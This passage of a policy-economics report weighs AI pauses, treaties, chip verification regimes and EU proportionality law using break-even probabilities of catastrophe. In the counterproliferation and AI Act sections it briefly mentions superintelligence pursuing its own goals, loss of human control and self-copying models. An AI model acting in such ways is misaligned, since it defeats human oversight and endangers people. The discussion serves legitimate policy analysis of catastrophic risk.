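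The reasoning is easiest to follow for state risk. Let δ(A) be the annual danger at technology level A. The total danger from moving through all the levels is the danger at each one multiplied by the time spent there:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (time spent per unit of A) dA

The probability of surviving forever is e^(−X). Moving through the levels twice as fast halves the time spent at each, which halves X. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain at either speed. Stopping forever at a level with any annual danger, however small, also makes X infinite.

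The December 2024 version of the paper gives an example where the annual danger is 0.1% and rising. A sudden leap that skips ten years of progress raises the probability of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. The leap would look reckless to people living through it because the danger jumps at once, but the world avoids the danger of the skipped years.

The effect of slowing down on step risk depends on how the danger per year varies with the speed of progress. Suppose the danger per year is proportional to speed raised to some power ζ. Halving the speed then doubles the time each step takes and multiplies its total risk by 2^(1−ζ). If ζ is 1, the risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, because running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, halving the speed halves the risk. If ζ is 0.5, halving the speed raises the risk by about 41%.

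As in Jones's models, richer people will give up more income for safety. Total danger can then rise at first and fall later, as pollution often does when countries develop, so slowing growth postpones the safer period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that this wealth effect makes faster progress safer in more cases, including some where ζ is above 1.

The paper's main result concerns technology as a whole, not each technology separately. The business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from it that caution should go into directing technology rather than slowing it, and that pausing only lengthens exposure to danger. The 2024 version points out that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering viruses may be better than changing the speed of everything. It also states that its argument isn't a case against regulating risky technologies, since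 stricter regulation is a large part of why growth makes people safer in the model. It assumes that governments weigh safety sensibly, but mentions Shulman and Thornley's argument that they do not.

In one of the paper's examples, slower technological growth can make long-run survival possible. The example assumes that danger rises in proportion to technology, while safety tools improve over time and, after t years, cut the danger to 1/(1 + t)² of what it would otherwise be. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total danger over all time is finite and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. People who want an AI pause generally have something like this in mind, because they expect safety research to continue while capability stands still.

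Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument still applies to a six-month pause. If better technology would end existing dangers that carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year, delaying it by six months adds 0.05 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Counting this as a backfire risk raises the probability needed to justify the pause from 0.3% to about 1.3%. The added risk may be smaller over the ten years of the common yardstick. It could even be negative if stronger AI would raise state risk instead of lowering it, because a pause would mean six more months with the present models and six fewer with the stronger ones.

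### Pauses that never end

The $0.5 trillion cost in the illustration applies only if the pause ends on time. Suppose there is a 2% chance that it becomes permanent and costs $50 trillion. The expected cost rises by $1 trillion, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the pause rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%. The next table shows other chances that the pause becomes permanent.

| Chance that the pause becomes permanent | Expected cost | p* if e = 5% |
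|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5 trillion | about 0.3% |
| 0.5% | $0.75 trillion | about 0.4% |
| 2% | $1.5 trillion | about 0.9% |
| 10% | $5.5 trillion | about 3.2% |

A person who accepts the median AI expert's estimate of 0.4% per decade should support the pause only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about one in 280. This limit is slightly too strict, because a permanent halt would also remove more of the danger. If a permanent halt removed half the danger, a pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent would remove 5.9% of it on average, and the probability needed to justify the pause would be about 0.75% instead of 0.9%.

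Legislators can try to keep a rule from becoming permanent with a sunset clause, which ends the rule on a set date unless they renew it, but the record is mixed. In 2001 Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. In 1998 it passed a three-year moratorium on taxing internet access, which it extended several times and made permanent in 2016. Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and after repeated extensions it was still in force twenty years later.

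Other temporary rules did end. The ten-year federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004. After an oil rig explosion caused a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling and lifted it about seven weeks early.

These cases are well known rather than randomly sampled, so they are no basis for the 2%, but they suggest that renewal depends on who loses money under the rule. Few Swiss farmers were eager to grow modified crops, and almost nobody lobbies for a tax on internet access. The drilling halt cost oil companies and Gulf workers money every day, and they complained loudly. An AI pause would resemble the drilling halt in this respect, so it is less likely to become permanent and more likely to end too early. That could change if the pause lasted long enough for incumbents to profit from it, for example because it kept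 new competitors from catching up.

Renewing a moratorium for a second six months might be justified if the first six had uncovered a serious danger. Renewal is a worrying cost when it happens because ending a rule takes effort and a politician could be blamed for whatever follows.

### Catching up afterwards

The cost of a pause depends partly on how quickly developers make up the lost time. In the licensing example, the newest models bring $300 billion a year in benefits beyond what older ones offer, so running six months behind costs about $150 billion a year. The $0.5 trillion in the illustration corresponds to staying six months behind for a little over three years. If developers caught up after one year, the pause would cost $150 billion, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it would be about 0.09%. If they were still six months behind after ten years, the cost would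 be $1.5 trillion and the required probability about 0.9%.

Developers would probably catch up quickly if companies kept buying chips during the pause. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, and research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power. A six-month pause at the start of an 18-month development period would then delay its end by only about 2.4 months, because the added chips would let developers do the work that would have taken 18 months in a little over 14.

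That is good for customers, but it loses much of the time the pause gained. Safety researchers would get six months with a fixed set of models and then face a faster series of new ones. If rapid steps are more dangerous than slow ones (ζ above 1), the rush after the pause could cancel some of its benefit. The pause may therefore not have both a low cost and an efficacy of 5% unless most of the safety work takes place during it.

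A regulator could limit the rush by capping how much the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call this an adaptive speed limit. In their model, where people learn both by waiting and by using the technology, it gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon midway.

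### Ending too early

A pause can be worse than no pause if it ends before scientists learn the answer. In the two-year example with irreversible harm, adopting immediately is worth $0.4 trillion, while waiting a year is worth $0.8 trillion if scientists learn the answer during that year and $0.2 trillion if they don't. A fixed one-year wait is worthwhile only if they have at least a one in three chance of learning the answer in time. If safety work were unfinished when the AI pause ended, and removed 1% of the danger instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the pause would rise from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

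The biological moratoria avoided this by ending when a task was complete rather than after a set period. The recombinant DNA moratorium ended quickly because the task was to hold a conference. For gain-of-function research, the task was to write a new federal policy, which took more than three years. Proving that AI systems are safe beyond reasonable doubt might never be finished, so a pause that depended on it would have a large risk of becoming permanent.

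Suppose a pause with a firm end date removes 3% of the danger, and a power to extend it would raise that to 5% by giving researchers time to finish their work. With the firm date, the pause is justified if the probability of catastrophe is at least about 0.5%. Ignoring the cost of the extra months, the power to extend lowers this threshold only if it adds less than about a 0.7% chance that the pause becomes permanent. A government could keep that chance low by allowing a single extension and requiring a new vote for anything longer.

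An early pause may also reduce support for a later one. If companies had paused in March 2023 and resumed six months later with little to show for it, many people would have concluded that pauses are pointless. They would have been harder to persuade to accept another once there were more dangerous systems to study.

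## Restrictions by one country and restrictions by treaty

A pause by American companies doesn't stop companies in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. After that, the danger would depend mostly on what the Chinese company did. How well a restriction works therefore depends on whether other countries join it, which a government has to guess in advance.

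### Putting compliance into the formula

Let q be the chance that rivals comply, e(joint) the share of the danger that a restriction removes if they do, and e(alone) the share it removes if only one country obeys it. Average efficacy is

e = q × e(joint) + (1 − q) × e(alone)

The last term can be negative. If the United States stops and a less careful rival builds superintelligence first, the restriction makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a joint restriction removes 40% of the danger and a restriction by one country raises it by 5%. Average efficacy is then 0.45q − 0.05, which is positive only if q is above about 11%. Below that, no probability of catastrophe justifies the restriction, even if it costs nothing. A higher probability of catastrophe makes the restriction more harmful, because the danger it adds grows in proportion to that probability.

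When q is above 11%, the required probability also depends on the cost. In the licensing example, being a year behind costs $300 billion a year. A country that halts development for ten years falls another year behind every year, so its annual loss reaches $3 trillion and the total is $15 trillion. The table shows the required probability for such a halt if acting alone raises the danger by 5% and if acting alone lowers the danger by 5%.

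| Chance that rivals comply (q) | p* if e(alone) = −5% | p* if e(alone) = +5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none is high enough | about 8.8% |
| 10% | none is high enough | about 5.2% |
| 20% | about 11% | about 3.7% |
| 50% | about 2.5% | about 2.0% |
| 90% | about 1.2% | about 1.2% |
| 100% | about 1.1% | about 1.1% |

These figures leave out lives that superintelligence might have saved. Nearly 8% of the population would die of ordinary causes during a ten-year halt. If superintelligence would have given those people long lives, the required probability is about 17% even with full compliance.

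The table also assumes that the country keeps its restriction whatever its rivals do. A treaty can be written to take effect only if they sign. If they refuse, no restriction takes effect and nothing is lost, so a low chance of signature doesn't raise the required probability of catastrophe, just as a bill's low chance of passing Congress doesn't. The required probability does rise with the chance that rivals sign and then cheat, and with how long they can cheat before anyone notices.

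Suppose there is an even chance that the other signatories cheat, but inspectors would discover any cheating within a year and the United States would then resume development. If American users stay a year behind for the rest of the decade, a failed treaty costs about $3 trillion. It also adds a tenth as much danger as ten years of undetected cheating would. The probability of catastrophe needed to justify the treaty is then about 1.3%, compared with 2.5% if the cheating is never discovered.

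### Slowing rivals by slowing down

Restrictions by one country alone could also reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies improve their models partly by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, and they could steal American algorithms or models. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

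We can add this to the formula. Let s be the amount by which rivals slow down, as a fraction of how much they would slow under a treaty. If efficacy rises evenly with s, then

e(alone) = −5% + 45% × s

Acting alone breaks even when s is about 11%, and it reaches the +5% in the table when s is about 22%. Someone who thinks a quarter of Chinese progress comes from copying should therefore expect an American halt to lower the danger slightly, even without a treaty.

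This works less well for a long halt than for a modest slowdown. A company can keep copying existing American models until it catches up, so it loses the benefit of copying only after the United States has lost its lead. The AI Futures Project's domestic proposals are meant to keep American companies slightly ahead. The group's example of strict safety requirements, with an efficacy of 47%, assumes that the United States acts alone and stays ahead of China. The example's figures are illustrative and far more optimistic than those in the table.

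### When racing gives way to coordination

Whether rivals comply depends partly on what they would gain by racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models this as a game between two countries, such as the United States and China. Each country chooses either to proceed cautiously or to move faster and put less effort into reducing risk. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the study defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks.

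The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces each country's benefit by c.

When its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates raises its chance of winning from a half to 1 − x, but it also incurs c. It gains by racing if

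(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

A country always gains by racing if its rival is racing, because the danger is there anyway. If the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger than the left-hand side, they have a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, one where both are cautious and one where both race. Each country then prefers caution as long as it trusts the other to be cautious.

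For example, suppose being first is worth $10 trillion more than being second, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a racing one. The left-hand side is then $3 trillion. With the reference loss of $3.4 quadrillion, c exceeds this if racing adds more than about 0.09 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If racing adds one percentage point, the countries face a coordination problem unless being first is worth over about $110 trillion more than being second.

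With the same payoffs, caution is the better choice if the chance that the rival is also cautious exceeds the $3 trillion gain divided by c. That threshold is about 9% if racing adds one percentage point of danger, and about 88% if it adds 0.1 points. Inspections are therefore most useful when the added danger is large enough to make cooperation possible but too small to make caution attractive without proof that the rival is cautious too.

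The study assumes that both governments agree about the danger. A government that thinks c is small will race even if its rival is worried, so evidence that convinces only Washington doesn't make China more likely to comply. The model also assumes that one racing country is as dangerous as two, so caution by one country removes no danger if the other races. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two racing countries might be more dangerous than one.

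They also consider a version in which AGI could arrive in any round and each country can punish cheating by racing from then on. This threat deters cheating only if somebody detects it and AGI is unlikely to arrive before the punishment has an effect. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems far away.

### Three labs and a common rule

Companies have the same problem within one country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three and maximises their combined value, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory racing the others requires a reduction of 8.3 points.

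The hurdle rises from 0.25 to 0.75 points because each laboratory counts only its own third of the hazard. The other 7.5 points of the difference come from the fear of losing the market to a competitor. The next table shows the results, with efficacy calculated from Gan's probabilities.

| Who slows down | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 months | 75% | 0 |
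| All three, by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% | about 37% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% | about 92% |

If one laboratory adopted the slowest pace and the other two didn't react, the probability would fall only to about 61%, which is an efficacy of 19%. Gan finds that the others would slow down somewhat in response, but that one laboratory's restraint still achieves much less than a common rule. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

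These results apply only loosely to countries. The laboratories in Gan's model are equally careful, so restraint by one never lets a more reckless one take the lead, whereas that is the main worry about China. The common rule also leaves out what customers lose by waiting more than four extra years.

### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a slower, jointly supervised path called Plan A, under which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with a much smaller request.

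| Proposal | Who must comply | How others check | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | All countries, led by the United States and China | Tracking chips, inspecting data centres, interviewing researchers | Decades without stronger general AI |
| Plan A | The United States and China, then every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain | Auditing licensed data centres, publishing research | About ten years' delay to superintelligence |
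| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | It asks for work on the necessary tools | Research and diplomacy |

### The draft treaty

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in American reporting rules. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the treaty would allow. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would apply to small companies and university laboratories as well as the largest developers.

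Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use and reports from whistleblowers. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls. If they tried to build superintelligence, they would face sanctions, then possibly stronger action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between only the United States and China would last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

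The most controversial part of the treaty is a ban on research that makes general AI more capable. The reason for the ban is that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, after three years a single chip could do what 16 chips do now, and no inspector could find every chip. Officials would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, who number in the thousands or tens of thousands by the draft's estimate. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a long halt work.

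Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks of the treaty. The United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would suffer losses, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could also misuse their powers to monitor computers and researchers, though Scher and colleagues expect this danger to be smaller than the danger from the concentration of power that would follow if one company built an obedient superintelligence.

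They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify the treaty. If a ten-year halt removed 80% of the danger and nobody cheated, the required probability would be about 0.55% with lost income as the only cost. If superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during the halt, the required probability would rise to about 9%, or about 18% for a twenty-year halt. A 10% chance is therefore more than enough to justify a long halt if only lost income counts, but it justifies little more than ten years if those deaths count too. Counting future generations would greatly lower these thresholds.

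The draft also relies on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous model. If existing models could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use those models as well as which new ones they train. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed now might need much more intrusive checks than the 2025 draft describes.

### Plan A and the hidden chips

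Plan A allows AI to keep improving under supervision. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, and development pauses in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then help solve the remaining safety problems. Each country regulates its own companies, and the other checks the results.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed to the plan, describes how the checks would work. Only a few companies design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so auditors could follow each new chip from the factory. Customer records and electricity use would reveal an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. The two governments would move these to licensed data centres open to each other's inspectors. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to prepare.

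According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Both costs are tiny compared with the $15 trillion cost of the halt in the earlier example. Cheap inspections can greatly lower the required probability of catastrophe because they limit how long anyone can cheat.

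A government could still hide the other 1.5% of its chips. The plan's forecasters estimate that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a project with 1.5% of the computing power would go about an eighth as fast, so work that takes 18 months at full speed would take about 12 years. The secret project would be faster if it could use other people's discoveries, and Plan A would publish most AI research.

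In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan warns that domestic publication would help foreign rivals, but Plan A would also bind the most important of those rivals.

The cost of Plan A depends on what people could do with AI below superintelligence. Plan A projects that the economy would grow by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, and that most of the income and many of the cures expected from superintelligence would therefore arrive without it. If weaker AI prevented half of the deaths that superintelligence would, a ten-year delay that removed 80% of the danger would need a probability of catastrophe of at least about 5% to justify it.

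The agreement could also collapse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent may be START, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It had detailed inspections and a 15-year term, and a party could withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. In 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation in a successor treaty, New START, which has since expired. An AI agreement with a 10% chance of collapsing each year would have only a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

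If the agreement collapsed, the result could be worse than never having had one, because the countries would resume the race with far more chips. Plan A therefore proposes what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement for destroying data centres built during the deal if it breaks down. Neither country could then use those data centres to race faster after leaving. But a collapse would become extremely expensive, and a government that wanted to race would have a strong reason to protect its own data centres.

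### The employees' letter

According to the AI Futures Project, the employees asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives examples of what an inspector might need to verify with such tools: that a group of chips is only running finished models, that a company is using an approved model for its research, or that a training run follows agreed code and data.

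Tools like these give governments an option they can use later. Suppose the tools cost $5 billion and raise the chance of a working treaty by one percentage point. If the treaty would last ten years, cost $15 trillion and remove 40% of the danger, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify the tools is about 1.14%, compared with 1.10% for the treaty itself, so the price of the tools adds little to the required probability.

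A person who accepts the median AI expert's estimate of 0.4% per decade wouldn't want that treaty today. They might still want the tools, because their estimate could change. If there is a 5% chance that new evidence will raise it to 5%, the tools are worth about $26 billion before the evidence arrives. If the estimate does rise to 5%, the treaty would be worth $53 trillion more than it costs. Verification takes time to develop, so a government that waits for the evidence before starting may be unable to act on it.

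### Why controls weaken

Even a well-run treaty gets harder to enforce over time, so controls can weaken even if no government changes its policy. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models people, companies and governments that compare the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After someone has demonstrated the capability, better chips, better algorithms and the spread of knowledge lower that cost. More of them then find the capability worth acquiring, and enforcement has to cover more of them.

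If the cost of a given training run falls by a factor of three each year, a run that costs $500 million today would cost about $2 million in five years. Enforcing a restriction would then mean watching thousands of small companies instead of a few large ones. If each developer independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 98% with two developers but only 37% with a hundred.

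Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools give governments a limited amount of time, which they should use to build defences. It may be easier to control the things needed to turn an AI capability into harm, such as the materials for a biological weapon, than the model itself. This approach is promising against misuse by people, but it gives less protection against a superintelligence that pursues its own goals, since nobody knows which materials it would need.

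### Amodei and Lifland on pausing now

On 30 November 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a second essay about pacing AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

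Lifland supports several of Amodei's domestic proposals but thinks they can't make the risk very small. Lifland thinks doing so would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough, but notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say so explicitly.

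The disagreement is partly about how much a treaty would add to domestic rules. Suppose a treaty costs $10 trillion more than the domestic rules. If the rules alone remove 90% of the danger and a treaty would remove 95%, the incremental required probability is about 5.9%. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that a treaty would add much more. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. Measured against the 75% starting risk in the group's domestic example, that is an efficacy of 80%. Acting alone has an efficacy of 47%, so the incremental required probability is about 0.9%.

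Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead, while the government tried to slow China down. The pause is therefore a temporary attempt to raise q, and if it fails, the country needn't commit to years of acting alone.

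The value of such a signal depends on the value of the treaty. Suppose a six-month pause costs $0.5 trillion and raises the danger by 0.5% if no deal follows. With a 5% probability of catastrophe, the pause is worthwhile only if it makes the ten-year treaty at least about 2.5 percentage points more likely. At 2%, it must make the treaty about 7 points more likely. At 0.4%, the treaty costs more than it is worth, so the signal has no value.

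It isn't clear that an American pause would make China more willing to sign a treaty. The United States would be giving something up, so a pause would be more convincing than a speech. It would also let Chinese companies catch up, which could make an equal agreement easier for China to accept. But if the United States had already paused without requiring anything in return, the Chinese government might prefer to wait. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept permanent second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to obtain a mutual deal.

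Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes the opposite difficulty in Washington. Plan A would attract China by sharing research and letting Chinese companies catch up, the concessions American politicians are most likely to reject. Inspections can prove that both countries are keeping an agreement, but the countries must first agree on which of them should give up more.

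Outside observers were cautious before a planned meeting in Washington between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was less pessimistic, noting that worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda. Plan A puts the chance that it, or something like it, happens at 5–20%. If that were the chance that China complied with a restriction the United States had already adopted permanently, the range would span the 11% threshold.

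## Proportionality in European precautionary law and the AI Act

A company that loses money because of an AI restriction can challenge it in court. In the European Union, the judges would ask whether the restriction is proportionate. It must help to achieve a legitimate aim, there must be no milder measure that would achieve that aim equally well, and its burdens must not be excessive compared with the aim. This test shares the break-even rule's idea that a more burdensome precaution needs a greater danger to justify it. Judges would not calculate a required probability, so they can apply the test even when nobody can quantify the danger.

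The precautionary principle lets governments act against a serious threat before scientists have proved that it is real. The best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference. Under Principle 15, scientific uncertainty about serious or irreversible environmental damage is not a valid reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

### The Commission's guidelines of 2000

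The EU's treaties mentioned the precautionary principle only in connection with the environment and did not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extended it to human, animal and plant health and explained how to apply it. Officials start with the most complete scientific evaluation they can get. They can invoke the principle if the evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves the size of the risk uncertain. Whether the risk is acceptable is then a political decision, and the right response may be a law, a research project or no action.

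A measure must be proportionate to the "chosen level of protection", meaning the amount of risk the government has decided society should accept. It must not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider milder options, such as tighter controls, before a total ban, although a ban is sometimes the only effective option. They should also treat similar cases alike and stay consistent with earlier measures.

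Choosing a level of protection first can lead to different decisions from the break-even rule. Suppose a government will accept at most a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the present danger is 1%. It needs measures that remove 90% of the danger. The $10 billion research programme from the earlier examples removes only 1% of the danger, which is far too little, even though it would reduce the expected loss by $340 billion. If the danger were 0.05%, the government would see no need to act, but the programme would still be worth its cost.

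The Commission partly corrects for this by also requiring officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, in both the short and long term. The comparison should include an economic cost-benefit analysis where feasible, along with other factors such as public acceptance. Protecting health takes priority over economic considerations.

Precautions remain in force while the evidence is incomplete and the risk is too high to accept, and officials must review them as new results arrive. This rule avoids ending a precaution too early, as a sunset clause might. But if the evidence about AI stays inconclusive for decades, a temporary restriction could last that long.

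### Pfizer Animal Health

For about thirty years, European farmers added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed because it made animals grow faster. Bacteria that became resistant to it could also resist related drugs that doctors needed for dangerous infections. Nobody had proved that feeding it to animals caused resistance in people, but in December 1998 the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban.

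The EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the additive, but the Court allowed the Council to disagree with the committee. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, explains that officials who reject scientific advice must give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. They need more than conjecture but don't have to prove the danger. The Court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), describes risk as involving "some probability" of harm but gives no figure.

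In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the Court of First Instance treated cost-benefit analysis as a specific form of the proportionality test. It first considered suitability, or whether the ban could help keep the drugs effective. Pfizer argued that resistance came mainly from doctors overprescribing antibiotics. The Court replied that a measure can be suitable even if others are also needed. A measure can therefore pass the suitability test even if its efficacy in the break-even formula is well below 100%.

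Two industry associations argued that the ban would increase resistance, because without the additive more animals would fall ill and farmers would treat them with more antibiotics. Some evidence came from Sweden, which had banned antibiotics as feed additives in 1986. Animal health suffered for about three years, but farmers then improved hygiene, and total antibiotic use in livestock fell. The Court accepted that countries with more intensive farming might have more difficulty, but did not find the ban manifestly unsuitable.

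The Court then considered whether the ban was necessary. Pfizer argued that the Council should have waited for research already under way, tightened veterinary checks or withdrawn the drug gradually. But antibiotic resistance is practically irreversible and could persist long after farmers stopped using the drug, and Pfizer hadn't shown that any milder measure would work. Although the United States and Australia had decided to investigate further before acting, the Court held that this didn't make the European ban disproportionate, because societies can accept different levels of risk.

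Finally, the Court weighed the burdens against the aim. Pfizer had lost the European feed market for its product, and Spanish farming groups estimated losses of about €30 million for their country's pork and beef producers. The Court gave public health priority over these losses and ruled against Pfizer. It also noted that farmers could raise animals without antibiotics, that four other antibiotic additives were still legal, and that the ban was provisional, with a review due by the end of 2000.

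The Court never had to say how likely the harm was. An illustrative calculation can start from the reports before it, which put the lost earnings of Swedish pig and poultry farmers at 86 million kronor. Sweden produced at most 1.5% of the EU's meat, so scaling up gives a cost of roughly €600 million for the whole EU. If losing the drugs would cause 10,000 deaths, valued at €10 million each, and the ban halved that danger, the probability of losing them would have to be at least about 1.2% to justify the ban. Someone who put the risk at 0.5% and someone who put it at 20% would disagree about whether the ban was worthwhile, but both could accept that the risk was more than conjecture.

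### What the AI Act's tiers measure

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, applies proportionality in advance by sorting AI into tiers with heavier or lighter duties. The European Parliament's research service says in its briefing *AI Act* (2025) that the law regulates AI systems based on the risks they pose and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

| Tier | What puts AI in it | Main consequence |
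|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A forbidden use, such as social scoring | A ban |
| High risk | Use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as hiring or policing, or as a safety component of certain regulated products | Risk management, checks on data, human oversight |
| Limited risk | A use that could mislead people, such as a chatbot | Disclosure that people are dealing with AI |
| General-purpose model | The ability to perform a wide range of tasks | Technical documentation and a summary of the training data |
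| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Extra testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security |

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the last tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in American reporting laws. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would just exceed the Act's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the tier because of its capabilities or number of users, and can revise the threshold.

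Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but no tier starts at a stated probability. The first three tiers depend mainly on how people use the AI, and the last two on what a model can do, with computing power as a proxy. A model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train stays above the computing threshold however much its developer later does to make it safe, so the threshold doesn't measure the danger that remains after safeguards.

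Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, criticize the Act for not directly addressing human extinction. The criticism is fair for the tiers based on use, since a rule about software used in hiring does little against a superintelligence. But the Act's preamble lists loss of human control and models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks, so the duties in the last tier cover part of the problem.

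### Whether the compute threshold is proportionate

The extra duties would probably pass the suitability step, because testing can reveal dangerous abilities before many people use a model. Necessity is harder to judge. A threshold based on computing power catches some harmless models, and one based on measured abilities would be more precise. But developers can calculate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test.

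How much this imprecision matters depends on what the duties cost. Suppose 20 companies each spend $20 million a year on them, for a total of $4 billion over ten years, and the duties remove 1% of the danger. Suppose also that only a tenth of the models above the threshold are dangerous enough to need the duties, so a perfect threshold would remove the same danger for a tenth of the cost. The table compares this case with one in which the same threshold is used for the $1 trillion restrictions from the first section, which remove 10% of the danger. Both rows use the reference loss and assume no backfire risk.

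| Measure | p* with the crude threshold | p* with a perfect threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and reporting duties | about 0.012% | about 0.0012% |
| Restrictions | about 0.3% | about 0.03% |

The median superforecaster's estimate, about 0.05% per decade, is high enough to justify the duties with either threshold, but it justifies the restrictions only if the threshold is perfect. A threshold that is only a rough proxy is therefore good enough for deciding who has to test and report, but not who has to stop.

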